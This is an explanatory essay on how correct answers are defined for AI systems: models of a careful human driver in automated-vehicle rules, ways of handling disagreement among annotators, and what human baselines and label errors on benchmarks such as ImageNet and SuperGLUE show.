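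3. It then brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. This is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.
4. Its deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds and stays there. The model never steers.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the other car at a steady 20 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The other car is 25 metres ahead when it leaves its wandering zone. During the 1.15-second reaction time, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres to 13.5 metres. The time to collision is then 1.35 seconds, so the model brakes.

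To avoid a crash, the car must lose 10 m/s before the gap runs out. While the model's braking builds up, the car loses 0.5 × 7.6 × 0.6 = 2.28 m/s and the gap closes by about 5.5 metres. Losing the remaining 7.72 m/s at full braking takes another 7.72² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 3.9 metres. The gap therefore closes by about 9.5 metres in total, leaving 4 metres to spare. The crash was preventable, so an automated system that hit the other car would fall short of the benchmark.

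If the gap had been 18 metres at the start, 6.5 metres would remain when the model began to brake. It would hit the other car with a speed difference of about 24 km/h, and the crash would count as unpreventable. At these speeds, the threshold between preventable and unpreventable crashes is a starting gap of 11.5 + 9.5 = 21 metres. Shortening the reaction time by 0.2 seconds would lower it to 19 metres, so which crashes a manufacturer has to prevent depends on the assumed reaction time. The regulation gives no source for its values, though a Japanese car industry document provides some background. One respondent to the British call for evidence cited 1.6 seconds, which courts consider a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive and respond to a hazard.

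The second model comes from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who criticize purely reactive models for leaving out anticipation. A careful driver who sees trouble developing slows down before it becomes an emergency, so their model predicts the paths of both cars and calculates two scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the car is failing to drive defensively, and the other measures whether a crash is imminent. While the second score is zero, braking increases in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once the second score rises above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

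Even at its hardest, the second model brakes more gently than the first. In the example above, it would need about 10.7 metres instead of 9.5 to lose the 10 m/s. Starting to brake 0.12 seconds sooner would make up the difference.

### Testing the models on real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues knew of only one earlier published test of the two models, and it used recordings of everyday motorway traffic. They instead used 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American project that fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each case another car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked. The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video, removed the volunteer's braking, and kept the volunteer's car at constant speed until the model being tested took over and braked. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

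| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 38 cases | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Started braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

(The first model never braked in four of the cases, none of which led to a crash. Its figures for timing and lane position cover the other 34.)

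The first model was later than the human in 27 of those 34 cases. All three of its crashes involved a car moving sideways relatively fast, and its fixed reaction time of 1.15 seconds helps explain why. If a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, its side is still 0.475 metres from the lane marking when it leaves the wandering zone. If it drifts at 0.5 m/s, it reaches the marking after 0.95 seconds, and the model can brake 0.2 seconds later. If it swerves at 1.5 m/s, it reaches the marking after about 0.3 seconds, and the model can't brake for another 0.8 seconds. People, by contrast, react faster when a situation is more urgent, at least in rear-end conflicts.

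The second model instead brakes too early. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. The earlier study of everyday traffic found that it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. The Joint Research Centre's objection to the first model seems right, but its own model brakes for cars that a competent driver would not expect to cut in.

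The sample is small. It also includes only near-crashes, so every volunteer avoided a crash, but this matters less because only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original search were crashes. A more important question is whether the volunteers were careful and competent. Olleja and colleagues excluded events involving distraction, but 66% of the drivers were under 35, compared with 32% of American licence holders, and younger drivers tend to be slower to notice hazards. The researchers think the group was probably average or somewhat worse. If so, the result counts more strongly against the first model, because a careful driver should have braked even earlier.

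A manufacturer could therefore show that its system matches the first model and still sell a car that crashes where ordinary drivers don't. The second model could make the test too strict. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly, as cars do, and suddenly changes lane a second or two later. The model has already slowed down because of the drift, so it avoids a crash that even a careful person might not have. The regulation would count that crash as preventable.

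Olleja and colleagues conclude that regulators need better models, tested against both near-crashes and crashes. They also propose that an automated system should never crash where a model of a careful driver would not, and that in general it should brake neither later nor earlier than the model. The requirement not to brake earlier makes sense for a model, because one that brakes too early misrepresents what people can do, but it is harder to justify for the car itself. Braking at every small movement in the next lane is a nuisance and may cause a crash behind the car, but a car that brakes early because its sensors have detected a real danger is driving better than the human.

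### A driver who always pays attention

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, compares its system with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on any potential collision. The Department for Transport calls this kind of benchmark an "ideal human driver", free of distraction and fatigue, and thinks that this driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions.

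Nobody drives with constant attention for a whole year. Even careful drivers sometimes glance at the radio or drive home tired, and their crash rate includes those moments. An always-attentive model is therefore a stricter benchmark than the record of real careful drivers. It is still a human benchmark, because constant attention doesn't let a person see in the dark or look in every direction at once. In the crash statistics that the department cites, Waymo's cars had far fewer serious crashes than a benchmark for ordinary drivers. Those statistics compare the cars with the traffic around them, while a reference model is used to test whether an attentive person could have avoided a particular crash.

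### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The same phrase now appears in a much broader international rule. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what Connected Automated Driving (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires, "as a general concept", that these systems be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver".

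The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries that belong to the underlying agreement on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will become binding at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News (2026) had reported that this would take roughly one month. Countries that object, or give notice that they do not intend to apply the regulation, are exempt.

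The new regulation is less precise than Regulation 157 tried to be. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of the vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports that accompany *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum. This avoids writing a faulty driver model into law, but somebody still has to decide what a competent and careful driver would do.

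The draft guidance largely leaves manufacturers to decide which human driver a self-driving car should match. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed an explanation of the human driver standard for the guidance, and a revised version describes the human driver as a basis for comparison that does not depend on the technology used. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking account of national differences. They may use a reference driver, as Waymo does, a list of behaviours, as in the British draft, or both, and the guidance does not favour either method. If they use data from a population of drivers, they should select and process it appropriately. The guidance adds no obligations beyond those in the regulation.

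This flexibility means that manufacturers' safety claims may not be comparable. Two manufacturers could both promise the safety of a competent and careful driver while one means an always-attentive model and the other means a set of good habits. An approval authority can reject a poor explanation, but it has no agreed driver to check the explanation against. In September 2026 a UNECE working party sent the guidance to the forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. If both timetables hold, the regulation will come into force before the guidance on how to interpret it is adopted.

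## What is the right answer when competent people disagree?

A government can require "careful and competent" driving and leave the details to manufacturers, but a dataset must have a definite answer for every example, and annotators often disagree. If three of five annotators call a comment offensive and two don't, developers usually store "offensive" and discard the other two answers. Whether that is sensible depends on why the two disagreed.

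### Slips, unclear inputs and different standards

Much of the research on disagreement among competent people uses a task called natural language inference. Annotators read a short text and a statement, and decide whether the text makes the statement true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

Some disagreements come from careless mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of this kind and give a one-sentence reason for each label. One text reported little effort to convert local people in Asia despite the Jesuit presence there, and the statement was that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, giving the reason that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has a speaker, so the reason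 probably belonged to another item. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected that reason.

Sometimes the input doesn't settle the question. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) asked 100 people whether a description of a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute implies that the person is "falling to safety". Fifty said yes and fifty chose neutral. Nothing in the text indicates whether the person was ever in danger, so reading it more carefully won't resolve the disagreement.

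People may also apply different standards to an input they all understand. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "You're being ridiculous", which one annotator finds offensive and another doesn't. Each would give their own answer again next week.

Slips are label noise. Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for the other two kinds, where more than one answer is defensible. Most of this variation seems to be between people who are each fairly sure of their answer. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item, but 83% of responses contained only one.

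### What people believe and what they write down

Chew and colleagues separate what an annotator believes from how reliably the annotator expresses it. They write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

The belief is μ_j + δ_ij. Here μ_j is the interpretation that people share, and δ_ij is how far this annotator departs from it. The other terms affect whether the label matches the belief:

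- β_j is the difficulty of the item for everybody.
- ρ_i is a lasting tendency of the annotator, such as missing sarcasm.
- σ_ijt is a passing lapse, due to tiredness or distraction for example.

Suppose two annotators label "Whatever you say, boss", and only one marks it as offensive. If the other annotator thinks sarcasm is harmless, the disagreement is in δ. If both think sarcasm is offensive but one regularly misses it, the disagreement is in ρ. The stored labels are the same in both cases, but only the annotator who missed the sarcasm would accept a correction. The traditional approach leaves out δ, so it counts every departure from the shared answer as an error.

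Chew and colleagues applied the framework to the VariErr data. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they defined it as a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected, the variation between items fell to 0.05 and the variation between annotators rose to 1.19. They conclude that the task is closer to having individual truths than a single shared truth.

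Chew and colleagues' third analysis, which examines whose labels each annotator accepts, makes this less convincing. By their own criterion, individual truths should produce large variances between labellers and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, relative to the variance between items. The variances were 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest, 1.16, was for judges, which may only mean that some of the four annotators were more lenient than others. Chew and colleagues also point out that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

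### Asking the same person again

Giving people the same items twice can reveal passing lapses. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had annotators judge the same images again after five months. The correlation between a person's old and new scores was 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different people. So part of the apparent disagreement between two people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

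Experts can also be inconsistent with themselves. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert repeated this for a total of three attempts per myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the inconsistency. The study involved a single reader and an unusually interpretive task, but it gives a reason not to treat one expert's labels as fixed.

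Consistency doesn't show that an answer is right. An annotator who always misses sarcasm, or a radiologist who learned the wrong sign for a disease, will keep making the same mistake. An inconsistent answer isn't necessarily a mistake either, because people change their minds and some text is ambiguous. The same person may read "Oh, that's just perfect" as sincere one day and sarcastic the next. Even annotators who agree on a label may have understood the text differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found the same label given for different reasons in about 13% of its data.

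Repeated labelling measures instability, but telling a mistaken habit from a different belief takes more information. For questions of fact, researchers can check the answer against the world. For other questions, they can ask people whether they stand by their reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did. At least a month after the first round, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons for an item, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, but 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that none of the people who had given it would defend. After the researchers removed those labels, an average of 1.5 labels per item remained.

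The 500 items came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so these rates would be lower in ordinary data. The annotators had also read one another's reasons by then. Some may have recognised a mistake, and others may have been persuaded by a better argument or gone along with the majority.

### Majority vote

Majority vote works well against independent slips. If each annotator is wrong one time in ten on a yes-or-no question, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time.

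Majority voting works badly when the wider population is divided. If 60% of people would say yes and 40% no, most members of a random panel of five will say no about 32% of the time, so the reference label depends on who is on the panel.

Nie and colleagues measured how often the majority answer changes when more people are asked. They took items from two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which the original five annotators had split three to two, and collected 100 new answers for each. The majority changed on 25% of these SNLI items and 32% of these MNLI items, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. One text described a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators had said it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the new 100 said it didn't. Even 100 answers don't always settle the matter, since on a sample of the MNLI items, the majority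 of a second group of 100 matched that of the first 86% of the time.

Other counting rules can produce labels that most annotators never chose. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives an example from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with emotions. For "Good because I've been waiting since September!", the five annotators answered:

- excitement and joy
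- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

The dataset kept any emotion that at least two people chose, so the reference label is "approval", which three of the five people did not choose.

### Estimating the annotators and the answers together

Majority vote also gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. Weighting annotators by accuracy seems to require knowing the right answers, which they were hired to supply. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

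Their method assumes that every item has one true label. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer the annotator might give for each true label. The method starts from a rough guess, such as the share of votes for each label, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the labels. Treat the current confusion matrices as correct, and calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
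2. Estimate the annotators. Treat those probabilities as correct, and recalculate every confusion matrix and how common each label is.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through the step of estimating labels with three annotators and two possible labels. In this example, label 1 is the true label for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%.

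| Annotator | Answers 1 when the truth is 1 | Answers 1 when the truth is 2 | Answer on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

To compare the two labels, multiply how common each one is by the probability of the three answers:

- Label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Label 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing each number by their sum gives label 1 a probability of 11% and label 2 a probability of 89%, although label 1 won the vote two to one. Label 2 is more probable partly because it is more common. But it would still have a probability of 66% if both labels were equally common, because A and B often answer 1 by mistake and C seldom answers 2 by mistake.

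The step that estimates the annotators counts this item as 0.11 of a case where A correctly answered 1 and 0.89 of a case where A answered 1 but the truth was 2. Adding up these fractions over all items gives A's new confusion matrix.

With this method, an annotator who answers without looking has no influence, but one with a consistent bias can still be informative. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to label the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 online workers per item. Most of the labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and they cost less than half as much. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts the method to a program that examines tissue slides several times, and identifies the program's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without any reference labels.

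As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the method assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is given. If a blurred shape misleads everyone in the same way, their agreement will look like reliability. The votes also can't show which label is which. The model fits them equally well if "cancer" and "no cancer" are swapped throughout and all the good readers are assumed to be nearly always wrong. *BayesPath* avoids this ambiguity by starting from a separate estimate of what each slide shows. Without such an estimate, one has to assume that most annotators do better than chance.

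The assumption that each item has one true label matters most here. It suits diagnosing tumours, but not judging whether remarks are offensive. Suppose three annotators have a high threshold for calling remarks offensive and two have a low one. The method will tend to estimate that the stricter two raise many false alarms and give less weight to their "offensive" answers, which treats a difference in standards as a lack of skill.

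### The whole distribution as the target

A specification can also keep all the answers and require a system to predict what share of people would give each one. In one item that Nie and colleagues used, Sadie was on a huge hike, pushed herself and reached the peak. People had to choose the likelier explanation of how the story got from its beginning to its end, either that she almost gave up midway or that she wanted to go to the top. The original dataset counted the second as correct, but 58 of 100 people chose the first.

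Round this to 60–40. A common score for predicted distributions is cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) ln q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of people who gave answer c, q(c) is the probability the model assigned to it, and the sum runs over all the answers. A lower value is better. Majority scoring depends only on whether the model's most probable answer is the most popular one.

| Model's probabilities | Majority scoring | Cross-entropy |
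|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | Correct | Infinite |
| 99–1 | Correct | 1.85 |
| 60–40 | Correct | 0.67 |
| 40–60 | Wrong | 0.75 |

Majority scoring gives full marks to both the 100–0 model and the 60–40 model. Under cross-entropy, the 100–0 model gets the worst possible score, because it gave zero probability to an answer that 40% of people chose. The 60–40 model scores −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67, the best possible score on this item. The 40–60 model fails under majority scoring but scores much better than the 99–1 model under cross-entropy.

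A model that hedges on every item scores worse on the items where people agree. If everyone gives the first answer, a model that predicts a 100–0 split has a perfect cross-entropy of 0, while one that predicts 60–40 scores 0.51. Using a distribution as the target also doesn't mean a system should answer at random. On an item where people split 60–40, a system that always gives the popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while one that picks answers at random in the same proportions agrees only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

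### Experiments with images and sentences

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records the distribution of people's answers for each of the 10,000 very small test images in CIFAR-10. On Mechanical Turk, 2,571 people sorted images into ten categories, giving 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image. Most images caused little dispute. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), more than 80% of them had an uncertainty score below 0.1.

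Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of image network on the usual single labels and then on the distributions of people's answers. With the distributions, average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a harder set with less typical examples, such as gazelles that counted as deer, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. These gains are small, but cross-entropy on the harder set fell from 2.9 to 1.8, and the networks were much less confident when they were wrong. In a follow-up comparison, single labels sampled from people's answers worked about as well as full distributions. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit by keeping individual answers instead of replacing them with the majority answer.

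People's answers here are only evidence of which animal is in the picture, so a 60–40 split between cat and dog measures how much the picture reveals and doesn't mean that both answers are true.

Nie and colleagues' dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 human answers for each of 4,645 items. They compared the distribution of these answers with the probabilities from the leading language models of 2020, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. On the MNLI items, the answers of a second group of 100 people were within 0.07 of the first group's. The closest model was at 0.31, slightly worse than a program that gave all three answers equal probability (0.30). More accurate models weren't reliably closer to the human distribution. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least, so benchmark scores should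 be read with the level of agreement in mind.

Those models are now very old, but *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested newer ones that can process video, three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL. The test used 300 posts that TikTok had removed around the 2024 state election in Saxony. People had answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. They mostly agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony, but agreed less on whether it was intolerant, whether it was meant to amuse, and whether it encouraged reflection.

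Ruiz and colleagues scored the models against the majority answer on questions where people agreed. For disputed questions, they ran each model five times and calculated the average squared difference between its share of yes answers and the share of people who said yes (the Brier score, where lower is better). On intolerance, the middle-sized Gemma scored 0.17 and the largest 0.31. The middle-sized Qwen scored 0.12 and the largest 0.20. They conclude that larger models are often worse at capturing disagreement.

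This is only partly right. The largest Qwen was the best of its family on the other two disputed questions, and the middle-sized Gemma also matched or beat the largest one on the agreed questions, so its advantage isn't specific to disagreement. More strikingly, a program that answered 50% for every post could never score worse than 0.25, yet all six models did worse on whether a post was meant to amuse, scoring between 0.26 and 0.38. The test may be somewhat unfair, since it used the models' own answers and not their estimates of the share of people who would say yes. A model can give the same answer in all five runs and still be able to predict that people will disagree.

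### A chosen panel

A moderator who knows that 40% of people will find a comment offensive still has to decide whether to remove it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that moderators need to know who disagrees, and should decide openly whose answers count. In the paper's system, the developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The correct output is the verdict this jury would give.

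A model simulates the jurors. It learns from past ratings how each annotator in the dataset tends to answer, then predicts how each would rate a new comment. The system draws 12 annotators who fit the specification and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many other draws and reports the median jury's rating.

The choice of annotators can reverse a majority vote. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators belong to group A and 20 to group B, and 70% of A but only 20% of B consider a comment harmless. Then 56 + 4 = 60 annotators consider it harmless, and a majority vote keeps the comment. On a jury with equal numbers from each group, the expected share who consider it harmless is (70% + 20%) / 2 = 45%, and a majority vote would usually remove it.

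Gordon and colleagues tested the jury model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. A standard model, which predicts one rating for everybody, missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average, and by 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model missed by 0.61, and by 0.65 for Black annotators. A version that used people's groups but not their individual rating histories missed by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which is a reason to be careful about using one person to represent a group.

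Eighteen moderators from Discord and Reddit were asked to design juries for an imaginary platform, and 16 of the designs could be analysed. The juries' share of non-White members was 2.9 times that of the dataset's annotators, who were 74% White. Their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. The choice of panel therefore affects outcomes, but the experiment couldn't determine which verdicts were better, because human judgement defines the right answer here. A jury's authority depends on who chose it and whether the people affected accept that choice. Those people might also object that no actual juror saw the comment.

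### Should the specification keep the disagreement?

Researchers who want datasets and tests to preserve disagreements between annotators call their position perspectivism. One practical argument for it is that people can calculate a majority later from the full set of answers, but can't recover those answers from the majority label alone. Another is that majority vote can unfairly overrule the people a remark is aimed at because few of them are annotators. The same issue arises when developers train chatbots on people's preferences.

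Disagreement can also be a useful warning on questions of fact. If 40% of attentive viewers see a pedestrian in a dark photograph, a car facing that scene should slow down. Training the car on the majority label, "no pedestrian", would discard that warning.

However, some of the disagreement in a distribution comes from carelessness. Nie and colleagues screened people strictly to prevent this. About 40% of those who tried the SNLI and MNLI tasks failed a five-question entry test, and the researchers blocked another 14% later for poor performance. Those who remained still scored only about 92% on control items where nearly everyone agrees. Mistakes alone might therefore explain a 93–7 split, like the one about the woman with headphones, but they are very unlikely to explain a 50–50 split. Asking people to confirm their reasons helps to separate mistakes from real disagreement, but it is expensive.

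A distribution of annotators' answers can also preserve their shared mistakes. If 40% of annotators believe the false claim that coffee cures depression, a system that gives the claim a 40% chance of being true has predicted their answers accurately but misjudged the claim. The distribution also describes only the people who were asked, so the answers of Mechanical Turk workers may not match those of a platform's users.

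When competent people disagree, the distribution of their answers can be one input to a decision rule. The need for a single decision, often raised as an objection to keeping disagreement, therefore seems to me an objection only to keeping it without such a rule.

If 40% of annotators find a comment offensive, a platform that removes anything a third of people find offensive will remove it, and one that requires a majority will keep it. Both platforms can use the same distribution of answers, so the choice of threshold has to be based on something other than those answers.

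## What does it show when a system matches or beats the human score?

When a test has reference labels, researchers can score people on it as well as programs. A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people, and researchers usually say a program that matches it has reached human level. How much that means depends on who the people were, whether the labels are correct, and how much the experts who labeled the test agreed with each other.

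### How one researcher became "human level"

The most famous human baseline comes from ImageNet. In the annual ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, including 118 for dogs. A program had five guesses per photograph and was marked wrong only if none of them matched the label.

Two people practised and then took the same test for the organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote the labelling tool, a web page that listed every class with 13 example photographs. The report compared both people's results with those of GoogLeNet, the program that won in 2014.

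| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's error rate | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error rate on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet had a higher error rate than the first annotator and a much lower one than the second. Only the first annotator's error rate, 5.1%, became well known. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from failing to consider the right class among the 1,000.

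A few months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% and described it as the first published case of a program surpassing humans on this task. Microsoft, where the researchers worked, announced that their system had "eclipsed the abilities of people". The margin over the human score was 0.16 percentage points. The first annotator had made about 76 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2% for that person's error rate. The human figure was therefore too imprecise to support the claim. The paper was more careful than the announcement, noting that the system still failed on images that people find easy, especially where context matters.

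Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much better comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers trained as labellers. They practised on particular groups of animals, wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog show judge with 20 years' experience. Each then labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that other researchers had gathered by following ImageNet's original procedure. An answer counted as correct if it named anything in the picture, even if it didn't match ImageNet's single label.

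| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The best model beat two of the five labellers on the ImageNet photographs but none on the new ones, because its accuracy fell by 5.9 points while each labeller's changed by less than one point. Shankar and colleagues put the five labellers 3 to 9 points ahead of the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman performance appeared. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best labeller scored over 99% on both collections, while the best model scored about 95% on the ImageNet photographs and about 89% on the new ones.

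This baseline has its own weaknesses. Labellers A, B and C had helped to decide which answers counted as correct, and had seen the test images before, though at least six months earlier. But D and E had done neither, and they still beat the best model on both collections. All five also spent months learning dog breeds, so their scores show what people can do with a lot of training rather than how well people usually do.

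### Baselines for language models

Human baselines for language tests were often flawed. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had produced them for SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks on which the best systems outscored people in six. On most of the tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered, usually 100. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, which is unlikely to have encouraged careful reading.

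The baselines also differed in how they combined several people's answers into a score. For most tasks, the human score came from a majority vote, but for one it was the average of individual scores. A majority vote cancels out most independent mistakes, so five people who average 90% on yes-or-no questions can score 99% together. A system that scores 95% would beat their average but not their majority vote.

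*Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. It found that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, and it included a checklist for improving them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, developers should similarly state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why.

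Even a well-chosen human baseline can mislead if people and programs reach the same score in different ways. Mitchell (2024), in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, gives the example of a program that classified photographs of skin cancers partly by whether they included a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to have one. A doctor's score on those photographs is a reasonable guide to how the doctor would do in a clinic, but the program's score isn't, because the clinic may not use rulers in the same way. More generally, Mitchell argues that beating people on a test named after an ability, such as "reading comprehension", doesn't mean beating them at the ability itself.

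### When the answer key is wrong

Declerck and colleagues reproduce a SuperGLUE question that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer is yes, so anyone who answers according to the passage is marked wrong.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. A program first flagged examples where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged example. For the two largest test sets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15%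 for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the program didn't flag.

An earlier estimate found that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong, and later estimates are higher. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as a test set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

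There is still no definitive set of correct labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared these labels with an earlier relabelling and found that only 86% of images got the same verdict from both on whether the original label was right.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) did that earlier relabelling for *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They showed raters each image with up to eight possible labels and used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the ratings. They then looked at images where a model's prediction differed from the original label and the raters had accepted only one of the two. The raters had usually accepted the original label over the predictions of early models, but they accepted the predictions of the best 2020 models more often than the label. By this measure, the best models trained on ImageNet's labels had become more accurate than the labels used to test them.

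Beyer and colleagues conclude that some of the models' apparent progress on ImageNet came from learning the habits of its labelling process, which raises their scores without making them any better at recognising objects. For example, photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, and any of these could have been the label. A program that named one of the visible objects at random would match the label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

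### How a better system gets a lower score

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the answer key is wrong on 100 of them. System A worked out most of the answers for itself. System B learned from the people who wrote the key and shares most of their misconceptions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers where the key is right (900 questions) | 870 | 880 |
| True answers where the key is wrong (100 questions) | 90 | 20 |
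| True accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Points where the key is right | 870 | 880 |
| Points where the key is wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Score on the test | 88% | 96% |

System A is right more often but scores 8 points lower on the test. A human baseline can be skewed in the same way, because people who share the key-writers' misconceptions will score well and an expert who knows better will lose points.

There is a formula for correcting a score when the key's errors don't depend on the system. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses it for human graders who mark a model's answers. Let θ be the system's true accuracy, s the chance that a right answer is marked right, and α the chance that a wrong answer is marked right. The observed score r is then:

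r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

With a key that is wrong on one yes-or-no question in ten, s = 0.9 and α = 0.1. A system with a true accuracy of 95% should score 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. Solving for θ recovers the true figure from the score:

θ = (r − α) / (s − α) = (0.86 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.95

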